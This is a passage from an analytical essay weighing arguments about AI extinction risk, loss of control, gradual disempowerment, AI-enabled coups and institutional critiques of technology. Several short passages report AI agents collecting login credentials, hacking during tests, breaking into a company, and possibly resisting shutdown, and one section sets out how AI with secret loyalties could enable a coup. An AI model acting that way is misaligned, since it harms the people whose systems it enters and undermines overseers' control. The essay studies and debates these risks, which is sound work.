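Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, and that his argument depends on nothing more. Language models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and forecast political events more accurately, often without special training in either. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people and several kinds of animal.

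He also cites a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, who "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person. They argue that largeness has no single meaning because some things are tall and others are wide, but a cruise ship is still larger than a person.

Alexander wins this exchange on the main point, and past predictions also support him. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, and GPT-4 soon did. Since then, Alexander notes, an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He accepts that today's models are uneven, but argues that if they keep improving, they will eventually surpass people even at the tasks the models do worst. He has no proof that they will keep improving for that long, but Pinker has given no reason why they should stop just short of human ability.

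A system doesn't have to be better than people at everything to escape their control. So even if Pinker is right that machines' abilities will stay uneven, that is less reassuring than he supposes. The July agents' abilities were uneven, since they were skilled hackers but kept overwriting one another's work.

A better objection is that extra intelligence may bring less and less extra power. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* is an email discussion with Pinker that grew out of an article on such diminishing returns. Some outcomes depend on so many small causes that even a brilliant forecaster cannot predict them far ahead. The correlations Alexander cites show that a model's abilities improve together, but not how much influence over the world the improvement would bring.

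### Whether knowledge needs slow experiments

Pinker adds that any intelligent system is limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only through observation and experiment. A machine would have to learn how to build a new weapon or take over an economy by trying things, not by deduction alone, and trials in the physical world take time and sometimes fail in public.

A model could improve at every written test and still have to wait for a cell culture to grow, so comparing one GPT with the next does not settle whether greater intelligence can overcome such delays. The objection that it can't is strong where knowledge depends on physical experiments. It applies strongly to *AI 2027*, in which the AI system needs new factories and working biological weapons.

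The limit is much looser in other fields. Mathematics needs no laboratory. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that, with Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Software does need experiments, but a system can run thousands of them in a day.

The most important case is AI research, which takes place largely in software. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that coming models could automate this research and improve themselves, and that people might lose control of the process. The *Persuasion* essay counters that nearly all processes of improvement eventually level off. It also compares AI that writes its own code to the programming languages that have made programmers' work easier for decades. Both points are reasonable, but self-improvement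 could level off far above human ability and still produce the systems that people worry about. AI that automates research would also choose what to try next, which programming languages do not do.

The same essay says it is reassuring that anyone can now click on a chatbot and read its reasoning. This is becoming less reassuring because leading models now do more of their reasoning out of sight.

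Having to run experiments will slow a dangerous AI system in some fields, such as manufacturing, but hardly at all in others, such as hacking. This delay supports the view that extinction would take a long time to bring about, and it gives people time to react if they know something is wrong.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Pinker's best-known argument is that alarmists confuse being clever with wanting power. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* summarises how, in the letter, he applies this argument to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. People evolved to compete for status, but nobody has to build that drive into a machine. In the 2022 exchange, he wrote of people imagining that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

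In comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, readers on a forum for AI safety researchers objected at the time that Pinker had misunderstood the other side. They were right, because the argument for instrumental goals doesn't require an AI to lust for anything. The July agents collected login credentials because the credentials were useful. Pinker's objection does work against a cruder claim, that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Richards and colleagues also reject that claim, noting that plants, though less intelligent than animals, probably drove many animal species extinct as they spread in the Late Devonian period.

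If intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, it doesn't bring kindness either, so his premise is awkward for other sceptics. Swoboda and colleagues quote the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing. Her view requires intelligence to shape a system's aims, contrary to his premise. The forum readers preferred the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, people have to give a system good aims deliberately, and they may fail.

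It is still unclear how strongly AI agents will pursue instrumental goals in practice. The evidence that they resist being switched off is still thin, so Pinker could fairly ask for more.

The two men agree more on practical matters than their tone suggests. Pinker takes seriously the threats of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate restraints, according to IT之家. The last of these is a form of the worry about loss of control, though it doesn't involve extinction. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal responsibility and human control. He also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. That recklessness weakens the checkpoints argument, which depends on those companies being careful.

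### What experts estimate

For a long time, the figure journalists quoted most came from a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, conducted in late 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way to reach that outcome. Different respondents answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but a change of wording that can double the median suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate. The survey is also three years old and predates most of the progress that now worries people.

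Personal estimates from insiders are higher. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade drew the most attention in September, and Geoffrey Hinton called it "not unreasonable" on British television, as Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts. Hinton's own estimate is 10% to 20%. Alexander has given estimates between one in five and one in three. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, gives 25% in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira.

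These estimates are hard to compare because Hubinger's covers ten years, while Alexander has given no date. The period matters because a steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. The people who volunteer estimates are also not a random sample of researchers.

*Prospect* complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill everyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, says he thinks Jacob Coxon was well placed to describe what his colleagues believed, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. People who build a model learn early what it can do, but this gives them much less insight into how governments, armies and markets would respond, which also affects any estimate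 of the risk of extinction.

Richards and colleagues try to infer researchers' beliefs from their behaviour. They argue that researchers who really thought extinction plausible would want to stop all AI research, yet most of them carry on working. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* makes the same point more harshly about Anthropic's staff. But people can think a project terribly dangerous and stay because they expect others to finish it less carefully. Even if that expectation is wrong, or an excuse for keeping a good salary, their staying does not show that they think the risk is low.

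### Why a top worry is not a probability

A survey that *Nature* reported in April 2026 seems to suggest less concern, with only about 3% of respondents naming extinction as a top worry. But comparing this figure with the 5% median doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is the median probability that individuals assigned to an event.

Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with falsehoods. They might all name falsehoods as their top worry because these are nearly certain and already happening. None would name extinction, yet the median probability they gave it would still be 5%. Conversely, a researcher who puts extinction at 1% might name it as the top worry because nothing else would be as bad.

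The 3% result is decent evidence that few of the respondents put extinction first. But a ranking also reflects how soon people expect a problem and whether they think they can do anything about it, so the result can't show that they consider the risk of extinction negligible. Citing it against Hubinger's estimate would be a mistake.

### The case against p(doom)

People in the AI world call this kind of personal estimate a p(doom), short for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Pinker, quoted by Robbins, dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, make a related complaint in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say that the safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to answer.

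This point has some merit. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on many days can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them, but nobody can check a probability of extinction that way. Forecasters can only test themselves on nearer-term questions, such as what the next model will be able to do, and Pinker told Alexander that bets should concern verifiable predictions. Alexander has done better than Pinker on such questions, which is a reason to trust him more on AI's abilities, but his record is little help in estimating the chance that capable systems would kill everyone.

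The *Breakthrough Journal* essay offers the most constructive version of the criticism. Its two authors, who have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental collapse, want people to examine specific routes to disaster instead of debating a total probability. They also think extinction is the wrong standard. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. The same war could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. Similarly, someone could have a very low p(doom) and still believe that AI might cause the worst event in history.

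They are less convincing when they call misalignment incoherent. They point out that people describe a model as misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction by hacking a website to find an answer. But a model that helps a terrorist does what its user wants and what its developer forbids, so the contradiction disappears once we specify whose intentions the model departs from. They are right that humanity has no single will for a machine to follow, but that isn't a problem when an agent breaks into a company while taking a test, because it has gone against the intentions of everyone involved.

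They also argue that every high-profile incident involved models under test, and that nobody has clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. This holds up fairly well for the most serious cases, including the one at Hugging Face, but it overlooks the smaller incidents that METR collected, many of which apparently happened in real use, not in the laboratory. Routine monitoring could have caught those smaller incidents, which supports the authors' view that ordinary safeguards matter a great deal.

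### Doubting extinction and worrying anyway

Some people who doubt that a rogue machine will exterminate humanity still want AI companies to slow down. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, tells Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause in AI development. He is fairly relaxed about rogue superintelligence and much more afraid that a handful of companies will use very powerful AI to weaken everyone else. He would even like researchers to stop working on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because he worries that an obedient superintelligence would obey those companies.

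The political scientist Francis Fukuyama writes in *Delegation and Destruction* that learning more about where AI may be heading has led him to appreciate its "real dangers". Most of the checkpoints involve delegation. A company lets an agent approve payments, or an army lets a system choose targets, because a person would take too long. Each decision can be sensible, and whoever made it can reverse it at first. Reversing it becomes harder once the staff who used to do the work have left and the rest of the organisation relies on the machine's speed.

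## How people could lose control without an AI takeover

People could lose control of their societies even if every AI system had the right objective and did what its user asked. Companies and governments could hand so many jobs to AI that people lose the influence those jobs gave them, or a small group could use AI to take power from everyone else. In both cases, technical and social causes cannot be separated, because AI's capabilities matter only through how companies, governments or plotters choose to use them.

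### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People force them to, by voting, striking or taking their business elsewhere. Institutions also cannot run without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

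Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and people mostly pay for it with money they earn by working. Pay for work has stayed near 60% of the economy for over a century. People in rich countries can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and because the customer has a job too. If AI did all of these jobs, the customer's money would have to come from somewhere else.

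People could lose control without any company intending it. A firm that requires a person to approve every investment will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so competition may push it to drop the requirement. And a student who thinks software will soon read X-rays has little reason to spend ten years learning to do it, so fewer people will be able to do the work if the software fails.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may be richer than today, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts prosperous people's loss of influence as an existential catastrophe only if they have also permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it.

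The state depends on people for more than votes. Kulveit and colleagues trace public schooling and wider political rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. They believe that investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan move from authoritarian rule to democracy within two generations. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. AI could do much of the taxable work, the surveillance and eventually some of the fighting. It could also draft and interpret laws. If these became too complicated for anyone to follow unaided, citizens would need an AI system to find out what their rights were.

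Culture is the hardest of the three to describe precisely. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and read could sustain such an ideology without people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. But people posted and reported on the conversations, so Sydney is weak evidence that a harmful idea could spread without them.

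Companies can influence the governments that regulate them and the public opinion that restrains those governments, so these systems may not correct one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same.

A remedy in one area can also weaken people in another. If AI takes away people's wages and the government replaces them with a universal payment, nobody goes hungry. But people then depend on the government for their income, while the government no longer depends on taxing their wages. This is the most convincing part of the argument, because it explains how a country could adopt one sensible policy after another and still leave its citizens with less power. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

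### A state that stops living on wages

An invented example shows how people could gradually lose bargaining power. A government gets 50% of its revenue from taxes on wages. Over several decades, automation cuts that share to 5%, while taxes on AI companies make up the difference.

| | Wages supply half of revenue | Wages supply a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Wage taxes lost if a fifth of workers strike for a year | 10 | 1 |
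| Wage taxes gained if better schools raise pay by a tenth | 5 | 0.5 |

Suppose strikers want better pensions, which would cost the government 4. In the older economy the government saves money by giving in, but in the later one it saves money by waiting for the strike to end. Better schools that cost 2 a year more than pay for themselves in the older economy but lose 1.5 in the later one. The government may still pay for both because voters insist or because ministers think it right. But a strike would cost the government nine-tenths less in the later economy, even though nobody has lost a vote or a legal right. The table understates the change, since a strike in the older economy would also have cut company profits and the taxes on them.

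The assumption that other taxes fill the gap is optimistic. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models the effect of automation on public finances, notes that governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so a falling labour share makes deficits worse. In its main model, wages rise while labour's share of income falls. Higher wages make public services more expensive, because these services employ many people and will probably automate more slowly than private firms. Workers might feel well off while their government runs short of money, and the owners of AI companies would be the obvious people to ask for it. Those owners would gain at least some of the bargaining power that workers lost.

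*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would help with the shortage of money but do less for citizens' leverage, because it would make the government more dependent on AI unless people also secured a say in how the money was spent.

### The comparison with oil

Some governments already depend on money that their citizens did not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of the research concerns oil. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews that research and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Among countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960, or at independence if that came later, he found that none with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy. A pooled analysis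 of 29 studies also found that oil harmed democracy.

The usual explanation resembles the invented example. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, and people who pay little tax demand less in return. There is less direct evidence for this explanation, and Ross calls the correlations across countries "somewhat fragile". However, one of the few field experiments, in the Blora district of Indonesia, supports it. People monitored public officials more closely after a treatment based on taxation, but not after one based on a windfall.

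Oil's effect on existing democracies is much less clear. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, some find no such effect, and others find that it can help bring down democracies in poorer countries. There are few oil-rich democracies to study. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. The oil research therefore gives good reason to fear that AI revenue would help existing dictatorships last, but it does not show that such revenue would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

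Even the finding about dictatorships has critics. The political scientists Haber and Menaldo used records going back to 1800 and found that the link between oil and autocracy disappeared or reversed once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. Ross and a colleague replied that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments seized the industry from foreign companies and began to keep the profits. If they are right, AI's political effects depend heavily on who collects the profits from it. A government that owned the AI companies would look quite like an oil state. If a few firms kept the profits instead, the government might come to answer to them.

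AI could also have a stronger effect than oil. Saudi Arabia still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, but a government with sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Gradual disempowerment can end without any visible crisis. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route, which ends in collapse. In what she calls accumulative risk, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. She contrasts it with decisive risk, the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or ruins its prospects for good. The standard example is a superintelligent system that seizes the world's resources.

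Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals steal people's identities by hacking their smart refrigerators and mirrors, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news turn on one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In her account, society could survive each of these problems alone, but the blackout becomes catastrophic because the earlier damage has left governments unable to organise a response.

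The accumulative account connects present harms to existential risk, two subjects that many writers treat separately. Kasirzadeh cites, for example, a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. On this account, fraud, surveillance and disinformation could be early stages of a catastrophe, so someone who reduces them may also reduce existential risk, even if they have no view about superintelligence.

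Kasirzadeh does not claim that every present harm works this way. A hiring program that rejects qualified women is seriously unjust, but it may not affect whether civilisation survives a blackout. It would be odd to need a link to extinction to justify fixing it.

She recommends addressing decisive risk with central controls on advanced AI, similar to those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to each watch their own sector and share data, the way financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system.

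Kasirzadeh explains persuasively how AI could make a crisis worse, but much less persuasively why the damage would be permanent. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread worldwide, but the world recovered from it.

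### Seizing power with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster and more deliberate route, in which a few people use AI to seize power illegitimately. Nearly everyone else would lose control of their government, perhaps for good, although this is not strictly loss of control over AI, since those few people would be directing the systems.

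Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders, and engineers to keep the power on. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to depose the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

When a plot needs fewer people, there are fewer who could object. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to about 82%. These figures are also illustrative, and they exaggerate the contrast, because plotters choose people they trust and a single refusal seldom stops a coup.

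Davidson and his co-authors worry about three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. They want developers to train systems to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and avoid limiting access to the most powerful abilities to a few people.

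Solving misalignment would not remove this danger, because a would-be dictator wants a system that faithfully obeys its owner. Stephen Casper worries about an obedient superintelligence for this reason. Gradual disempowerment would increase the danger, because a government that had automated its police and tax offices just to save money would already have removed many of the people who might refuse an unlawful order.

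There are two good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is close. Replacing an army takes robots and weapons as well as software, and the hardware is slow to build. A plotter would also need much more capable AI than courts, rival companies and other governments, which could otherwise use their own systems to mount serious opposition. Sole access is therefore the most worrying of the three dangers, especially if AI begins to improve itself quickly inside one company.

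### Votes, ownership and resistance

People could lose their jobs to AI and still keep legal authority over it. Voters could elect a government that taxed or banned it, and shareholders could dismiss a board that let it run the company. Kulveit and colleagues accept that these legal rights might survive, but expect them to matter less. A minister might ask one AI system which laws to pass, another to draft them and a third to explain them. The minister could refuse at any point, but would have little independent basis for doing so.

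Owning shares may not protect people forever either. Kulveit and colleagues point to the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' loss was relative at worst, since few of them became destitute. Legal authority is probably the best protection citizens of democracies have, provided they use it while governments still need them for other reasons.

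Past automation is another reason for doubt. Machines have taken over weaving, laundry and arithmetic, yet workers' share of the American economy has stayed much the same and democracy has survived. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people to move on to more complicated ones. People who use calculators still have to know which sum to do, for example, but AI might take over both the old work and the new. How reassuring this history is depends on whether there will always be enough work that people do better than AI, or that customers want a person to do.

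Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts leave out politics. He finds that feedback in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh only ever makes things worse. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technology and sometimes changed its course. He borrows a historian's image of technology as an open door that people may decide not to walk through.

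He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies that gain from replacing people would use their growing wealth to turn policy and public opinion in favour of replacing them. That would make resistance harder but not impossible. A law requiring firms to keep people in charge would bind them all, so none would lose out to a rival by complying, and a treaty could do the same for countries. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon demanded limits on AI at the same conference, which suggests that opposition could be broad. But Jedlička doesn't expect this opposition to be peaceful. He thinks the expectation of superintelligence could by itself cause upheaval before any such system exists, which he calls a social singularity.

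### Testing a slow process

Gradual disempowerment is difficult to test because a society undergoing it could look much like a healthy one. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages therefore wouldn't count against their argument, and neither would economic growth, low crime or regular elections, which they say could all accompany relative disempowerment.

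*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats loss of control as a serious danger but says the concept still needs a formal framework, even for military systems alone. It warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. These would show how far AI had replaced people, but not whether people had lost influence as a result. A better test would check the steps in the argument, such as whether governments that rely less on wage taxes also respond less to strikes and spend less on schools than similar governments elsewhere. If they do, that would support the argument. If they are just as responsive, that would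 cast serious doubt on it.

Some evidence could come sooner from people who already work with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully independent agents. Such teams might win because they are cheaper or faster, even if their work expresses different values from the work of people alone. Important work could then drift from what people want even though every team included a person. Researchers can already look for such differences by comparing work done with AI assistants to work done without them.

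### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies began to argue in public about how much authority people should give up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". Meta's Alexandr Wang then wrote on 22 November that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

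Neither named Anthropic, but on 25 November Axios linked such remarks to opinions inside the company. Its unnamed sources said some employees associated with Dario Amodei agreed that people will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's summary of the story, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, adds that competitors were privately worried about a political backlash against such talk. Anthropic disputed the account, and a spokesperson said that Amodei had consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains its Claude models to preserve human control.

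Amodei called the suggestion "absurd". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes a long post in which he compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said people have defended for millennia as faster and more decisive than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, nobody should sacrifice self-determination for efficiency. He did not address some of his earlier remarks, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and in late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders".

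CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei is willing to let AI drive cars, design drugs and write software, but wants democratic institutions to keep making political decisions. He also thinks companies may have to slow or pause some kinds of automation to give workers time to adapt.

The distinction is reasonable, and it makes the February remark easier to reconcile with his denial. But it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Assessing taxes, drafting regulations and assigning police patrols are all tasks, and a government could automate them one at a time without voting to be governed by AI.

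His critics face a similar difficulty. Amodei complained that some chief executives call AI "just a tool" while doing nothing different with their own products. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to intervene. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is also automating quickly. It told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. Amodei says AI systems that build their own successors may need limits, but he has not said where those limits should be.

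## Whether institutions, not technology, are the real cause of harm

Many people who distrust AI companies accept that the technology can do great damage, but think the damage comes from whoever owns and directs it. In its strongest form, their claim is that the same machine helps or hurts people depending on who controls it, what they want from it and who can stop them. A society that replaced its machines and changed nothing else would soon suffer similar harm from the new ones. If so, researchers who study how AI systems might escape control are working on the wrong problem, because people need to control companies and governments instead.

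### Machinery and its owners

The claim is far older than AI. Karl Marx opens the chapter on machinery in *Capital Volume One* (1867) with John Stuart Mill's doubt that any invention had yet lightened anyone's daily work. Marx replies that owners installed machinery to get more unpaid work from their employees, not to make their work easier.

He divides the working day into two parts. In the first, workers produce enough to cover their own wages, and in the second they work for the owner for nothing. Suppose the day lasts 12 hours and the first 6 cover wages. If machines make food and clothing cheaper, 4 hours may be enough to cover wages, and the owner gets 8 hours of free work instead of 6, while the workers' day stays the same length. An owner with other aims could have used the same machines to shorten the day to 10 hours and still received 6 hours of free work.

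Marx also observed that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way owners used machines rather than the machines themselves. Critics who want the public to worry about AI companies rather than AI are asking for the same change.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang said in a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". He asked listeners to imagine a world run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. He thought people there would worry much less about a new machine because companies could not use it to ruin their lives.

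This is convincing about unemployment, but Chiang claims only that good institutions would let people judge a technology on its own merits and drawbacks, not that they would make every technology harmless. Some technologies would still look bad. Free child care would not protect Danes from an engineered virus, and a basic income would not remove an AI agent from a hospital's computers. Chiang's point about capitalism also doesn't rule out an AI rapidly improving itself into a superintelligence. He has separate reasons for doubting that this could happen, which the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarises.

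In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi blame whole systems rather than owners. They start from an internet joke that depicts language models as shoggoths, the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebelled against their makers. They answer that markets and bureaucracies are much older monsters of the same kind.

In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) explains that markets and bureaucracies work by summarizing complicated information. A company that makes car batteries can buy lithium knowing only its price, and an official can deal with a family knowing only which boxes on a form apply to it. Such summaries let millions of strangers cooperate, but nobody understands the whole system, and someone who loses a job because a price changed has no one to appeal to.

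Every summary leaves something out, and the omissions help some people and hurt others. Farrell and Shalizi illustrate this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) with the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders there sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell all of it at the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to organise against something so technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to cause similar disputes, because models also compress a great deal of information and lose some of it.

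Unlike Marx's and Chiang's, their version explains how a system can do harm without a villain. But it also makes the original claim harder to act on, because nobody owns the price system and so there is no owner to replace.

### Technologies that favour certain kinds of power

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Winner (1980) thought the institutional view was a useful correction that people took too far. Taken literally, it implies that machines don't matter at all, and that identifying the powerful people behind a machine explains everything important about it.

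One of his cases supports the institutional view. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his Chicago factory. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then they had served their purpose. Unskilled workers could run them, which had let McCormick get rid of the skilled men who organised the union.

His example of the tomato harvester is harder to reconcile with that view. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked a whole row in one pass and cut costs by about $5 to $7 a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only very large growers could use one. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody planned this. The machine's price and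 size favoured big farms, whatever its inventors wanted, although a different design or research programme might have had other effects.

Winner's stronger claim is that some technologies leave almost no such choice. Any state with an atom bomb, democratic or not, needs a strict chain of command to control it. He finds similar arguments as far back as Plato, who thought that a ship at sea needed one captain and an obedient crew. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that workers in a cotton mill would have to keep to its timetable even after a revolution had made them its owners. Winner distinguishes technologies that require a particular form of authority, such as the bomb, from those that only suit one. He leaves open whether railways and factories require one, since worker-run plants in Yugoslavia and elsewhere suggested that other arrangements might work.

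AI is probably more like the harvester than the bomb in how it affects who holds power. Training a leading model is very expensive, which favours a few rich companies. But Farrell and Shalizi point out that small, cheap models could spread power more widely if they became good enough to do much of the same work.

The bomb is the better comparison for loss of control, because some machines have properties that any owner must guard against. An agent that is good at hacking and looks for ways around obstacles needs close monitoring, whether a corporation, a ministry or a workers' cooperative runs it. Such precautions can themselves do harm. Winner feared that widespread use of plutonium as fuel would lead governments to wiretap and investigate ordinary citizens to prevent theft, and strict controls on dangerous AI could create similar pressure for surveillance.

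### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits, many of whom owed nothing. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was "not technically an AI system", and its main calculation was simple division. Robodebt is a good test of the claim that institutions, not technology, cause the harm, because the system was too simple to be beyond human control.

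Australian law based a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals that employers had reported, often for a whole year. When a total didn't match what someone had declared and the person didn't explain the difference, the system spread the total evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit.

Suppose someone earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the next 13, and claims benefits only while out of work. The system treats this person as earning $1,000 every fortnight. The table uses invented benefit rates, under which a person with no income gets $500 a fortnight and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

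| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | $50 |
| False overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty would raise it to $6,435. The yearly total and everything the person declared are correct. The only error is assuming that the money arrived in equal amounts.

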